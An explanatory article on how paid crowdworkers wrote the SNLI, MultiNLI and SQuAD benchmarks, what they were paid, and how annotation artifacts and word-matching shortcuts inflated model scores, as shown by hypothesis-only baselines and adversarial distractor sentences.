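# Amazon Mechanical Turk and crowdsourced language benchmarks: SNLI, SQuAD and annotation artifacts

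## How paid online workers wrote SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD

SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD are three large collections of English questions that researchers have used to train and compare programs for understanding text. SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, 2015) and MultiNLI (the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, 2017) test whether a program can tell if one sentence follows from another. SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, 2016) tests whether it can find the answer to a question in a paragraph of Wikipedia. Each became a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers on which researchers rank programs by score.

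Crowdworkers wrote the questions. They take small jobs on an online labour platform and are paid a little for each one or by the hour. Hiring them made it affordable to collect hundreds of thousands of examples, but the data also picked up the writing habits of a few thousand people working quickly from the same instructions. In 2018, several research groups showed that these habits revealed many of the answers to the inference questions. The way the workers did the job therefore partly determines what a score on these benchmarks measures.

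### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Workers wrote SNLI and SQuAD through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that Amazon opened in late 2005. The name refers to an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, according to In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*. At one time, more than 500,000 workers had signed up, Kauffman writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), and their jobs included surveys, data collection and content moderation.

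An employer on the platform, known as a requester, posted a task with a price. Amazon called each task a HIT, short for human intelligence task. A worker accepted the task and submitted the result. The requester then either approved the work, which released the payment, or rejected it, in which case the worker got nothing. Requesters could limit a task to workers with certain qualifications, such as an approval rate above 95%, so a rejection could also make a worker ineligible for later tasks.

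Pay on Mechanical Turk was usually low. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser plugin to log 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted much more of the work. Workers also earned nothing for time spent searching for tasks, or for tasks that they gave up or that requesters rejected. Workers chose whether to install the plugin, so the sample may not represent the whole workforce.

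Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. In August it announced that the service would close on 30 September but gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) confirm that Mechanical Turk closed permanently on that date. Requesters had a further 30 days to approve or reject the last submitted tasks, and any they left alone were approved automatically.

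### The inference task and the demand for data

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true given another, the premise. A program labels the hypothesis as entailment if it is definitely true, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be true. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They explained the labels to workers with a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field", and one sample sentence for each label.

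| Label | The new caption had to be | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | definitely true of the photo | "There are animals outdoors." |
| Neutral | possibly true of the photo | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." |
| Contradiction | definitely false of the photo | "The pets are sitting on a couch." |

A reader can't tell from the caption whether the dogs are puppies or whether they are after a stick. The third sentence is a contradiction because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. Workers could use whatever they knew about the world, so the standard is an ordinary reader's judgment, which is looser than logical proof.

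The correct label for a pair of sentences can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the label is neutral if they may describe two different boats. Neither assumption works for every pair. If every pair were assumed to describe one event, a sentence about the appointment of a Supreme Court justice would contradict one about somebody's lunchtime sandwich. If no pair were, almost all the remaining contradictions would be between broad universal claims. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem by having both sentences describe a single photo. A worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can then safely assume that "the dog" in the next sentence is the same animal.

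NLI is attractive as a test because it seems to isolate meaning. Translation and dialogue require a program to produce fluent text as well as understand it, whereas an NLI program only has to choose among three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, which introduced MultiNLI, that the only hard machine learning problem a program must solve to succeed at NLI is representing what sentences mean. Their argument holds only if the data don't give programs an easier way to find the right label.

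Researchers had small NLI datasets before 2015. The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of competitions, had produced carefully hand-labelled sets of fewer than a thousand examples each. SICK, from a 2014 competition, had 4,500 training examples. Much bigger datasets existed, but software had labelled them, with many errors. Neural networks had not been competitive on the small sets because they need many examples to learn their many parameters.

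Bowman and colleagues showed the benefit of SNLI's size with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word. When they trained it on SICK alone, it labelled 71.3% of SICK's test pairs correctly. When they trained it on SNLI first and then on SICK, accuracy rose to 80.8%. The same two-step training did not produce competitive results on one of the older challenge sets, whose 800 training examples were too few for the network to adjust to an unfamiliar kind of text.

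### SNLI

For SNLI, a worker saw a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that an earlier crowdsourcing project had produced for some 30,000 photographs. The worker wrote three new captions, one for each label. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became the hypotheses. Bowman and colleagues withheld the photograph so that the label of each premise-hypothesis pair would depend on the text alone.

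In this procedure, workers started with a label, such as "definitely false", and wrote a sentence to fit it. This kept the three labels equally common and gave workers more freedom than earlier projects, in which they had edited existing sentences. Bowman and colleagues set no minimum length and accepted noun phrases as well as full sentences. They also ran a page of answers to frequent questions, which grew as the work went on. It warned, for example, against reusing the same sentence for many captions, which they had seen in a few cases.

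About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 sentence pairs, an average of about 230 pairs, or 76 captions, per worker, though the work was unevenly spread. About 4,000 of the pairs came from a pilot study that used captions from another collection. Hypotheses average 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for premises, and Bowman and colleagues observed that hypotheses tended to be as short as possible while still making the label clear. The paper does not give the rate of pay.

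Bowman and colleagues then had other workers check about a tenth of the pairs, roughly 57,000. Four of these workers labeled each pair, which made five labels with the writer's own. A label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. At first the researchers admitted any worker with a high enough approval rate. They found random guessing in an early batch, deleted it, and then restricted the job to about 30 workers they trusted.

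Of the checked pairs, 98% received a gold label and the other 2% had no majority. All five labels agreed in 58% of pairs. The gold label matched the writer's intended label in 91.2% of pairs and differed from it in 6.8%. Annotators agreed least on neutral. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. For example, the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" was paired with a hypothesis about a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella. Three annotators labeled the pair neutral, one labeled it entailment and one labeled it contradiction. Neutral is defensible because the costume might be a fairy's, but a reader who pictures the scene differently will choose a different label.

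Bowman and colleagues divided SNLI into 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs for tuning a program and 10,000 test pairs for the final score. Each Flickr30k caption appears in only one of the three parts. Annotators checked all the development and test pairs, but only about 37,000 of the training pairs, or 7%. For the other training pairs, the label is the one the writer intended.

This kind of checking catches wrong labels. The annotators read both sentences and judged whether the label fitted. They were not asked whether someone could guess the label from the hypothesis alone, and the writing protocol did leave such clues.

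### MultiNLI

Two years later the best programs were within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI, which left little room to tell strong programs apart. Captions were also a narrow kind of English. Modal verbs such as "should" and verbs of belief such as "know" each appeared in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs. Williams and colleagues still had workers write three sentences per premise, but they drew the premises from ten genres of written and spoken American English, including telephone conversations, fiction, travel guides, government documents and the report of the 9/11 Commission. In MultiNLI, 28% of development pairs contained a modal verb and 19% a verb of belief.

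MultiNLI has about 433,000 pairs. Its training set covers only five of its ten genres. The matched test set comes from those five genres and the mismatched test set from the other five, so the mismatched score measures how well a program handles kinds of text it never trained on. MultiNLI was much harder for programs than SNLI. ESIM, a neural network close to the best then available for SNLI, scored 86.7% on that corpus and about 72% on both MultiNLI test sets when trained on the corresponding data.

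Williams and colleagues hired an organised group of 387 annotators for MultiNLI through Hybrid, a crowdsourcing service similar to Mechanical Turk, and collected none of the data on Mechanical Turk itself. The group was smaller than SNLI's, and if all 387 members wrote pairs, each produced about 1,100 on average, nearly five times the SNLI figure. Any one person's habits could therefore affect a larger share of the data.

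Because no shared photo linked the sentences in a pair, Williams and colleagues expected disputes over whether both described the same event. They wrote five versions of the instructions for different genres, tested them beforehand and discussed them with the annotators. For the checking stage, they labelled 1% of the pairs themselves and paid a $1 bonus each time a worker's label matched theirs. Agreement was almost the same as for SNLI, with 58.2% of checked pairs unanimous and 1.8% without a gold label.

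### SQuAD

Reading comprehension had the same shortage of data. The good hand-made datasets were small, and the large ones consisted of sentences in which software had blanked out a word. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) created *SQuAD* to provide a large set of real questions. They randomly picked 536 of the 10,000 most prominent English Wikipedia articles, as ranked by the links between them. After dropping images, tables and any paragraph shorter than 500 characters, they had 23,215 paragraphs, and crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions about them.

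Every answer in SQuAD is an answer span, a stretch of text copied from the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", copied from a sentence in a weather passage about water vapour that falls under gravity. A program gets no list of options and may pick any stretch of the passage. Computers can easily score answers in this format, but the questions are limited to what the passage states.

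The SQuAD researchers posted the work through Daemo, a crowdsourcing marketplace that used Mechanical Turk to reach workers. In *Daemo*, Gaikwad presented the marketplace as a remedy for workers' resentment of low pay and unreasonable rejections on existing platforms, and for requesters' distrust of the results. Workers had to live in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 tasks, with 97% of them accepted.

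SQuAD workers went through an article one paragraph at a time, with about four minutes for each. They wrote as many as five questions per paragraph and highlighted the shortest piece of text that answered each one. The instructions called for five questions and described four or three as worse. Workers wrote 4.6 on average.

SQuAD workers could see the paragraph while they wrote questions about it, so it was easy to borrow its words. Rajpurkar and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling workers to use their own words, repeating the reminder above every paragraph, showing examples of good and bad questions, and disabling copy and paste. Workers could still retype a phrase, or keep a sentence's word order and change a word or two, and the remaining overlap later helped programs answer the questions.

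Rajpurkar and colleagues paid $9 an hour. At four minutes per paragraph, a worker earned 60 cents a paragraph, or 12 cents a question when writing five. An average article of 43 paragraphs came to just under three hours of work and about $26. The rate was above the federal minimum wage and far above the median of $2 an hour that Hara and colleagues measured in the same period, though their figure also counts time on tasks that workers abandoned. Workers left positive comments about the job on Turkopticon, a website where they rate requesters.

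At 60 cents each, the 23,215 paragraphs would have cost roughly $14,000 if workers kept to four minutes per paragraph. Amazon's fee, which rose from 10% to 20% in 2015 according to Engadget's *Amazon makes it more expensive to get people to do stuff* (2015), would add another $2,800. A second group of workers read the development and test questions and marked the shortest answer they could find, so that each of these questions had at least three answers. They answered five questions in two minutes for the same $9 an hour, or 6 cents an answer. If those two sets held a fifth of the questions, as they held a fifth of the articles, two more answers to each question cost about $2,600. With fees on everything, SQuAD's questions and answers would have cost around $20,000.

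## Predicting the label without reading the premise

In SNLI, a program given only the hypothesis can pick the right label about two times in three. One sentence should not be enough, because the label of an NLI pair describes how its two sentences relate. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". The label is entailment if the premise describes two boys swimming in the pool, contradiction if it describes two women swimming there, and neutral if it describes two girls playing basketball.

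### The hypothesis-only test

To test a dataset for this problem, researchers delete the premise from every pair in both the training and test data. They then train a new classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, and compare its accuracy with the majority baseline, the score for always giving the most frequent label. On SNLI, where the three labels are almost equally common, that baseline is 34.3%. A classifier that scores much higher must be using patterns in the hypotheses that correlate with the labels.

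Three Stanford students, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman, came across the problem while studying whether a program would do better if it also had the photograph behind each caption. In their course report, *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, two classifiers given only the hypothesis scored 62.1% and 64.6%. The same classifiers scored 71.8% and 73.3% with both sentences, so removing the premise lowered their scores by less than ten points. Training on premises alone gave 33%, as expected, since every premise appears with all three labels. Potts dates the project to 2016 and credits Keselman with the observation in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of slides for the course.

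In 2018, three groups reported that a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on MultiNLI's matched test set and 52.3% on its mismatched one. Always guessing the most common label on MultiNLI would score about 35%. Tsuchiya got 63.3% on SNLI with naive Bayes, an even simpler method that combines evidence from individual words.

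These percentages include lucky guesses. Suppose the hypothesis determines the label in a share k of the pairs, and the classifier guesses at random among the three labels on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/3, so an accuracy of 0.67 gives a k of about 0.5. By this estimate, clues in the hypothesis determine about half of SNLI's labels and about 30% of MultiNLI's. The estimate is rough because most clues only make a label more likely.

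Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets. Their classifier, a neural network that reads the hypothesis in both directions and turns it into a list of numbers, beat the majority baseline on six. The table gives accuracy on the test set, except for MultiNLI, which uses the matched development set.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
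|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from older annotations | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Software generated them | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
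| SICK | Rule-based edits of existing sentences | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Gains relative to the baseline were largest on the two datasets that crowdworkers wrote to order. On SPR, however, the network scored higher without the premise than the best published program, which used the premise and scored 80.6%.

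The four datasets without any gain are also the four smallest, so a lack of training examples may partly explain the result. Tsuchiya also found no gain in SICK, where his classifier predicted "neutral" almost every time, but SICK has less than a hundredth as many training pairs as SNLI.

### Words and sentence length

Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word points to a label with a conditional probability:

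p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

A word's score for a label is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in hypotheses with that label. In SNLI, a word that carries no information about the label scores about 0.33 for each label. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction, and "Nobody" scored 1.00.

Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

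PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Because p(word, label) / p(word) is p(label | word), the formula equals log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]. With three equally common labels and natural logarithms, "sleeping" and contradiction score ln(0.88 / 0.333), or about 0.97. A word unrelated to the label scores 0, and a word that occurs only with that label scores ln 3, or about 1.10.

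Rare words can reach that maximum by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each word's count in each class before calculating PMI. A word that occurs ten times, always in contradictions, is then treated as occurring 310 times, 110 of them in contradictions, and its PMI drops from 1.10 to about 0.06. The PMI of a word with thousands of occurrences hardly changes.

The highest-ranked words suggest how workers wrote their hypotheses. For entailments, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and referred to men and women as people. These changes make the description of a scene vaguer, so it stays true.

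For neutral hypotheses, workers added a plausible detail that the caption left open. Typical words are "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite". "Because" is also common, since captions seldom give a reason for what people are doing. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis adds that she does so "to help provide for her family".

For contradictions, workers often used a negative word such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They also described people as asleep. Most captions describe somebody doing something that a sleeping person cannot do, so the same sentence contradicts nearly any caption. Three of the ten most frequent give-away words that Poliak and colleagues list for contradiction are "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". "Cat" is also on the list, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

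The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length was a weaker clue in MultiNLI.

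The 67% score comes from many small clues combined, and no single word accounts for much of it. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted "sleeping" 1,747 times in a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, or in just over 1% of them. When they limited a naive Bayes classifier to the ten most informative words, it barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

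### Why checking the labels missed the problem

SNLI's checkers judged each pair on its own. In one example printed by Bowman and colleagues, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping." All five annotators labelled the pair a contradiction, so it fully met the standard of the checking stage, even though the word "sleeping" is one of the strongest clues to a label in the dataset.

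People can spot a clue like this only by counting "sleeping" across thousands of hypotheses and finding that most of those containing the word are contradictions. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people reason about examples one by one, while a learning program is built to find patterns that recur across a large set. More checkers or stricter voting would have made the labels more reliable but left the same skew.

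### What caused the patterns

Gururangan and colleagues suggested that workers used rules of thumb to write quickly, and that some of these rules came from the sample sentences in the instructions. The sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most typical of entailment. The neutral sample adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". The sample contradiction puts the dogs on a couch, and Proebsting and Poliak found that 81% of the uses of "couch" in SNLI are in contradictions.

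This is only a correlation, and the researchers who wrote the samples may have thought of the same obvious answers as the workers. Copying the samples also can't explain every artifact, because none of the three contains a negation or describes anyone asleep.

Experimental evidence from other tasks suggests that samples in the instructions influence what workers write. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 crowdsourced datasets, most of them for question answering and none for NLI. On average, 73% of the sample questions or sentences in a dataset's instructions shared one wording pattern, and about 61% of what workers then wrote followed it. When they collected new questions for two of the datasets without samples in the instructions, the pattern was much rarer. However, these patterns were ways of opening a question, such as "How long", and did not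 reveal the answers.

Haste is a weaker explanation, because writers with more time left similar clues. For *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues hired 19 professional annotators, who spent three to four minutes on each premise and got regular feedback that discouraged obvious patterns. When these annotators wrote three hypotheses from scratch for each premise, as MultiNLI's workers had, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 57.9%, compared with 56.8% on MultiNLI when it had equally little training data.

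Changing the form made more difference. In another version of the task, each box already held a copy of the premise, which annotators edited to fit the label. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. The 17-point drop is too large to be sampling error, even though the scoring sets may have had as few as 300 pairs.

Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021), in *IndoNLI*, compared Indonesian sentence pairs written by two groups under a procedure like MultiNLI's. The lay writers were 27 computer science students who volunteered, and the experts were five of the paper's authors, each with at least seven years of experience in language processing. The best hypothesis-only classifier scored 59.8% on the students' test pairs and 46.0% on the experts', against majority baselines of 36.7% and 34.9%.

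Expertise may not explain the gap. The classifier trained only on the students' sentences, so it learned their habits and not the experts'. The experts also had instructions to spread their examples over many kinds of reasoning, from idioms to arithmetic, which would make anyone's sentences more varied. Negation was still associated with contradiction in the experts' pairs, where 62% of the uses of *tidak* ("no" or "not") were in contradictions, compared with 80% in the students' pairs.

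Proebsting and Poliak replaced the crowd workers with GPT-4 and two openly available language models, all from 2023. They gave the models SNLI's instructions and trained hypothesis-only classifiers on what the models wrote. These classifiers scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on SNLI. The models' sentences were far more repetitive than the workers'. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, usually to contradict what the people in the caption were doing. The models may have seen SNLI in training, but their sentences had few words in common with the workers' sentences for the same captions.

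SNLI's crowdworkers, the Indonesian students, the professionals and the language models all had to write a new sentence for a label chosen in advance. Some sentences fit a label whatever the premise is, and a writer who finds one has no reason to look for something subtler. The task itself therefore seems to be the main cause of the artifacts, and the sample sentences seem to have contributed.

Other ways of building a dataset leave clues too. In SPR, software produced hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" from templates. Poliak and colleagues' network correctly predicted that the first was true and the second false. A language program ought to have this kind of knowledge about the world, but it makes the premise unnecessary.

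A cruder flaw in FN+ is that its ungrammatical hypotheses are mostly labeled "not entailed". Software made the hypotheses by replacing a word of the premise, which often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of the hypotheses by hand. Of those the network had correctly classified as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly classified as not entailed.

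### Easy and Hard test pairs

A high hypothesis-only score proves that the hypotheses contain clues to the label, but not that programs that see both sentences rely on them. Researchers still have to draw this distinction, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does in a study of AI judges that look for the mistake in an AI agent's work.

Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. Pairs that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone became the Easy set, and the rest became the Hard set. They trained three of the strongest neural networks of the time on the full training data, including the premises, and scored them on both sets.

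| Network | SNLI, all | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI Easy | MultiNLI Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DAM's scores on the easy and hard pairs are consistent with its reported overall accuracy of 84.7%. Easy pairs make up 67% of SNLI's test set, so the weighted average is 0.67 × 92.4 + 0.33 × 69.4, or about 84.8%.

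Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the networks rely heavily on artifacts and that researchers had overestimated the networks' ability. The drop of about 20 points on SNLI supports this, but the Hard set consists of the pairs on which the clues were missing or pointed to the wrong label. FastText scores 0% on it by construction, and a network that used only the same clues would do about as badly. Random guessing would score about 33%. The three networks scored 69% to 73%, so they must have got a good deal of information from the premise.

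For the same reason, the Hard score underestimates what a network would score without the clues. If the hypotheses carried no information, fastText would still label about a third of the pairs correctly by chance. Weighting DAM's scores accordingly, one third Easy and two thirds Hard, gives 77%. By that estimate, clues in the hypothesis added seven or eight points to each network's SNLI score. The calculation assumes that Easy pairs are easier only because of the clues, and the paper reports no human scores on the two sets to test this.

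The Hard set also contains shortcuts. Feng and colleagues made their own split with BERT, a stronger neural network, which scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone. When they added a single word from the premise, its last noun, accuracy rose to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the pairs that had been Hard. In one case the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The network correctly chose contradiction, apparently because people in the training captions smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because "camera" does not contradict the hypothesis. But the word does carry some information about the scene, so it is hard to say whether the network used a shortcut or made a reasonable guess.

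Tsuchiya had made a similar split with his naive Bayes classifier and added a more direct test. He trained two neural networks on complete SNLI pairs, then replaced every word of the test premises with an unknown-word marker. The accuracy of a network that depended on the premise should have fallen to about a third. On the pairs that naive Bayes had labelled correctly, the two networks still scored 66.0% and 56.7%, while on the remaining pairs they scored about 34%. Both had therefore learned to predict labels from the hypothesis alone, though the test does not measure how much they do this when the premise is available.

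## How SQuAD questions could be answered by matching words

Every SQuAD question had an answer somewhere in its passage, so a program never had to decide whether the passage answered the question. It could look for a part of the passage that shared many words with the question and pick a nearby phrase of the right type, such as a date for a question that began with "When". This weakness differs from the one in SNLI, where the workers' habits revealed the label. SQuAD questions have no labels, and because each answer is a stretch of the passage, a program that never sees the passage has no text to copy the answer from.

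A January 2018 article in The Verge, excerpted on downes.ca, gave the example of a seemingly hard question, "Whose authority did Luther's theology oppose?" The passage contains a sentence about Luther's theology challenging "the authority and office of the Pope". A program can match "Luther", "theology" and "authority", then choose the other person in the sentence, without knowing what authority is.

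### Exact match and F1

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of a program's answers that are identical to a reference answer, meaning one that a crowdworker marked. F1 gives partial credit for words in common. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". For a single answer:

precision = shared words / words in the program's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

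F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and a program answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Scoring ignores articles, so the program's answer has four words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the one that gives the highest score is used. A program's overall F1 is its average over all questions, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

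Rajpurkar and colleagues gave the monsoon phrases as an example of how people's answers differ. They calculated a human score by treating one worker's answer to each question as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references. Rajpurkar reported in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (2017) that people scored 82.3% on exact match and 91.2 on F1 on version 1.1 of the dataset. Most mismatches were differences in which extra words people included, so the exact match score does not mean that people misunderstood 18% of the questions.

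### Withholding the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton ran the equivalent of the hypothesis-only test on SQuAD with QANet, one of the best neural networks of the time, in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018). To withhold the question, they paired passages with randomly chosen questions. To withhold the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the answers to its questions among them.

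QANet scored 79.1 F1 on the normal task, 14.8 without the right question and 4.0 without the real passage. Random guessing had scored about 4 in the original SQuAD experiments. QANet's 14.8 suggests that some phrases in a passage are likelier answers than others, whatever the question, but the effect is small. On Who-did-What, a dataset of news articles with a name blanked out, another network scored 67.0% normally and 52.2% without the right question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed".

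Their test shows that a SQuAD question or passage alone reveals little about the answer. It cannot detect a shortcut that relies on comparing the two, because it always removes one of them.

### Question words and answer types

The first paper on SQuAD already contained signs that matching words could help answer its questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that scored candidate phrases using features such as the words they shared with the question. It reached only 51.0 F1, but it chose a phrase from the correct sentence 79.3% of the time, so most of the difficulty was in choosing the exact words within the sentence.

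The model also did best when the type of answer left few candidates. It scored 72.1 F1 when the answer was a date and 31.2 when it was a verb phrase, while people scored 93.9 and 82.4. A passage may contain only two or three dates, so knowing that the answer is a date rules out nearly every other phrase.

SQuAD questions could usually be answered from one sentence of the passage. Of 192 questions the researchers examined by hand, only 13.6% required information from several sentences. But the matching was not always literal, since about a third of the questions used a synonym for an important word in the passage, and 64% had a different grammatical structure from the sentence with the answer. A baseline that relied only on overlapping words scored just 20 F1.

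Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, described the shortcut as choosing an answer that is of the type the question asks for and is close to important words from the question. One of their examples is "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?" The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches, then lists several buildings with dates. A reader has to connect the two sentences to understand why the dates are relevant, but the rule only requires finding the date next to the church's name, 1688–1692, which is correct.

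Weissenborn and colleagues built a small neural network around this rule. It compared the type of each candidate phrase with the expected answer type and measured how many question words were nearby, but ignored word order. It scored 56.2 F1 on the development set. They then built FastQA, which used an LSTM to read the passage in order and marked the passage words that matched the question. FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, when the best single system on the leaderboard had 77.9. On the development set, an LSTM without the marks scored 58.2, and adding a yes-or-no mark for each passage word raised that to 71.8.

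The researchers also checked 50 of FastQA's correct answers by hand and found that the rule would have produced 44 of them. This is weak evidence that FastQA used the rule, since a careful reader would have given the same answers. The mistakes are more informative, and the researchers attributed 35 of 55 to the rule. For example, one question asked which religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism. According to the passage, Buddhism flourished, "especially Tibetan Buddhism", while Taoism suffered persecution. FastQA answered "Tibetan", which is next to "Buddhism", a word from the question.

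### Adding a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested the shortcut directly. They added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. A program that understood the passage should have ignored the sentence, while one that matched words and types should have been drawn to it. They made the sentences in five steps:

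1. Software altered the question so that it asked about something else. It replaced nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. It chose a false answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list. In this case, the false answer was "Central Park".
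3. It combined the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five workers on Mechanical Turk each corrected the sentence, and three others removed versions that were ungrammatical or contradicted the real answer.
5. The researchers added an approved sentence to the end of the passage.

In another example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. In the passage, John Elway won that game at 38, and BiDAF, a neural network, answered correctly. The researchers then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." BiDAF changed its answer to Jeff Dean, although the new sentence is about a different man, number and game.

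Jia and Liang tested sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions from the development set. In the main version, they tried up to five approved sentences per question and kept the one that led to the worst answer. In the other version, they added one approved sentence chosen at random. The table gives F1 scores, and the average for the random sentence is calculated from the sixteen published scores.

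| | Original passage | Worst of up to five sentences | One random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| Mnemonic Reader, the least affected neural network | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

The human score fell by 13.1 points in the main version of the test, mostly because of how it counted ordinary mistakes. Three workers answered the question for each version of a passage, and the majority answer counted. With five versions, the test used the worst of the five groups' results. If each group misread 5% of questions at random, the chance of at least one mistake among five groups would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, even if the added sentences misled nobody. With one random sentence added, the human score fell by only 3.4 points, compared with about 29 for the systems.

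On questions they answered correctly before the extra sentence was added and wrongly afterward, the four systems studied most closely took their answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

Other details fit the word-matching explanation. BiDAF was more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the question had copied a phrase from the passage. Of the questions it still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. It also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the added sentence to share with it, so that sentence is less likely to mislead the model.

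Some failures had little to do with matching words from the question. Jia and Liang also built ten-word strings of gibberish by trial and error, keeping the words that lowered the scores most. The average F1 of four systems fell from 75.7 to 6.7, and it still fell to 46.1 when the strings contained only common English words.

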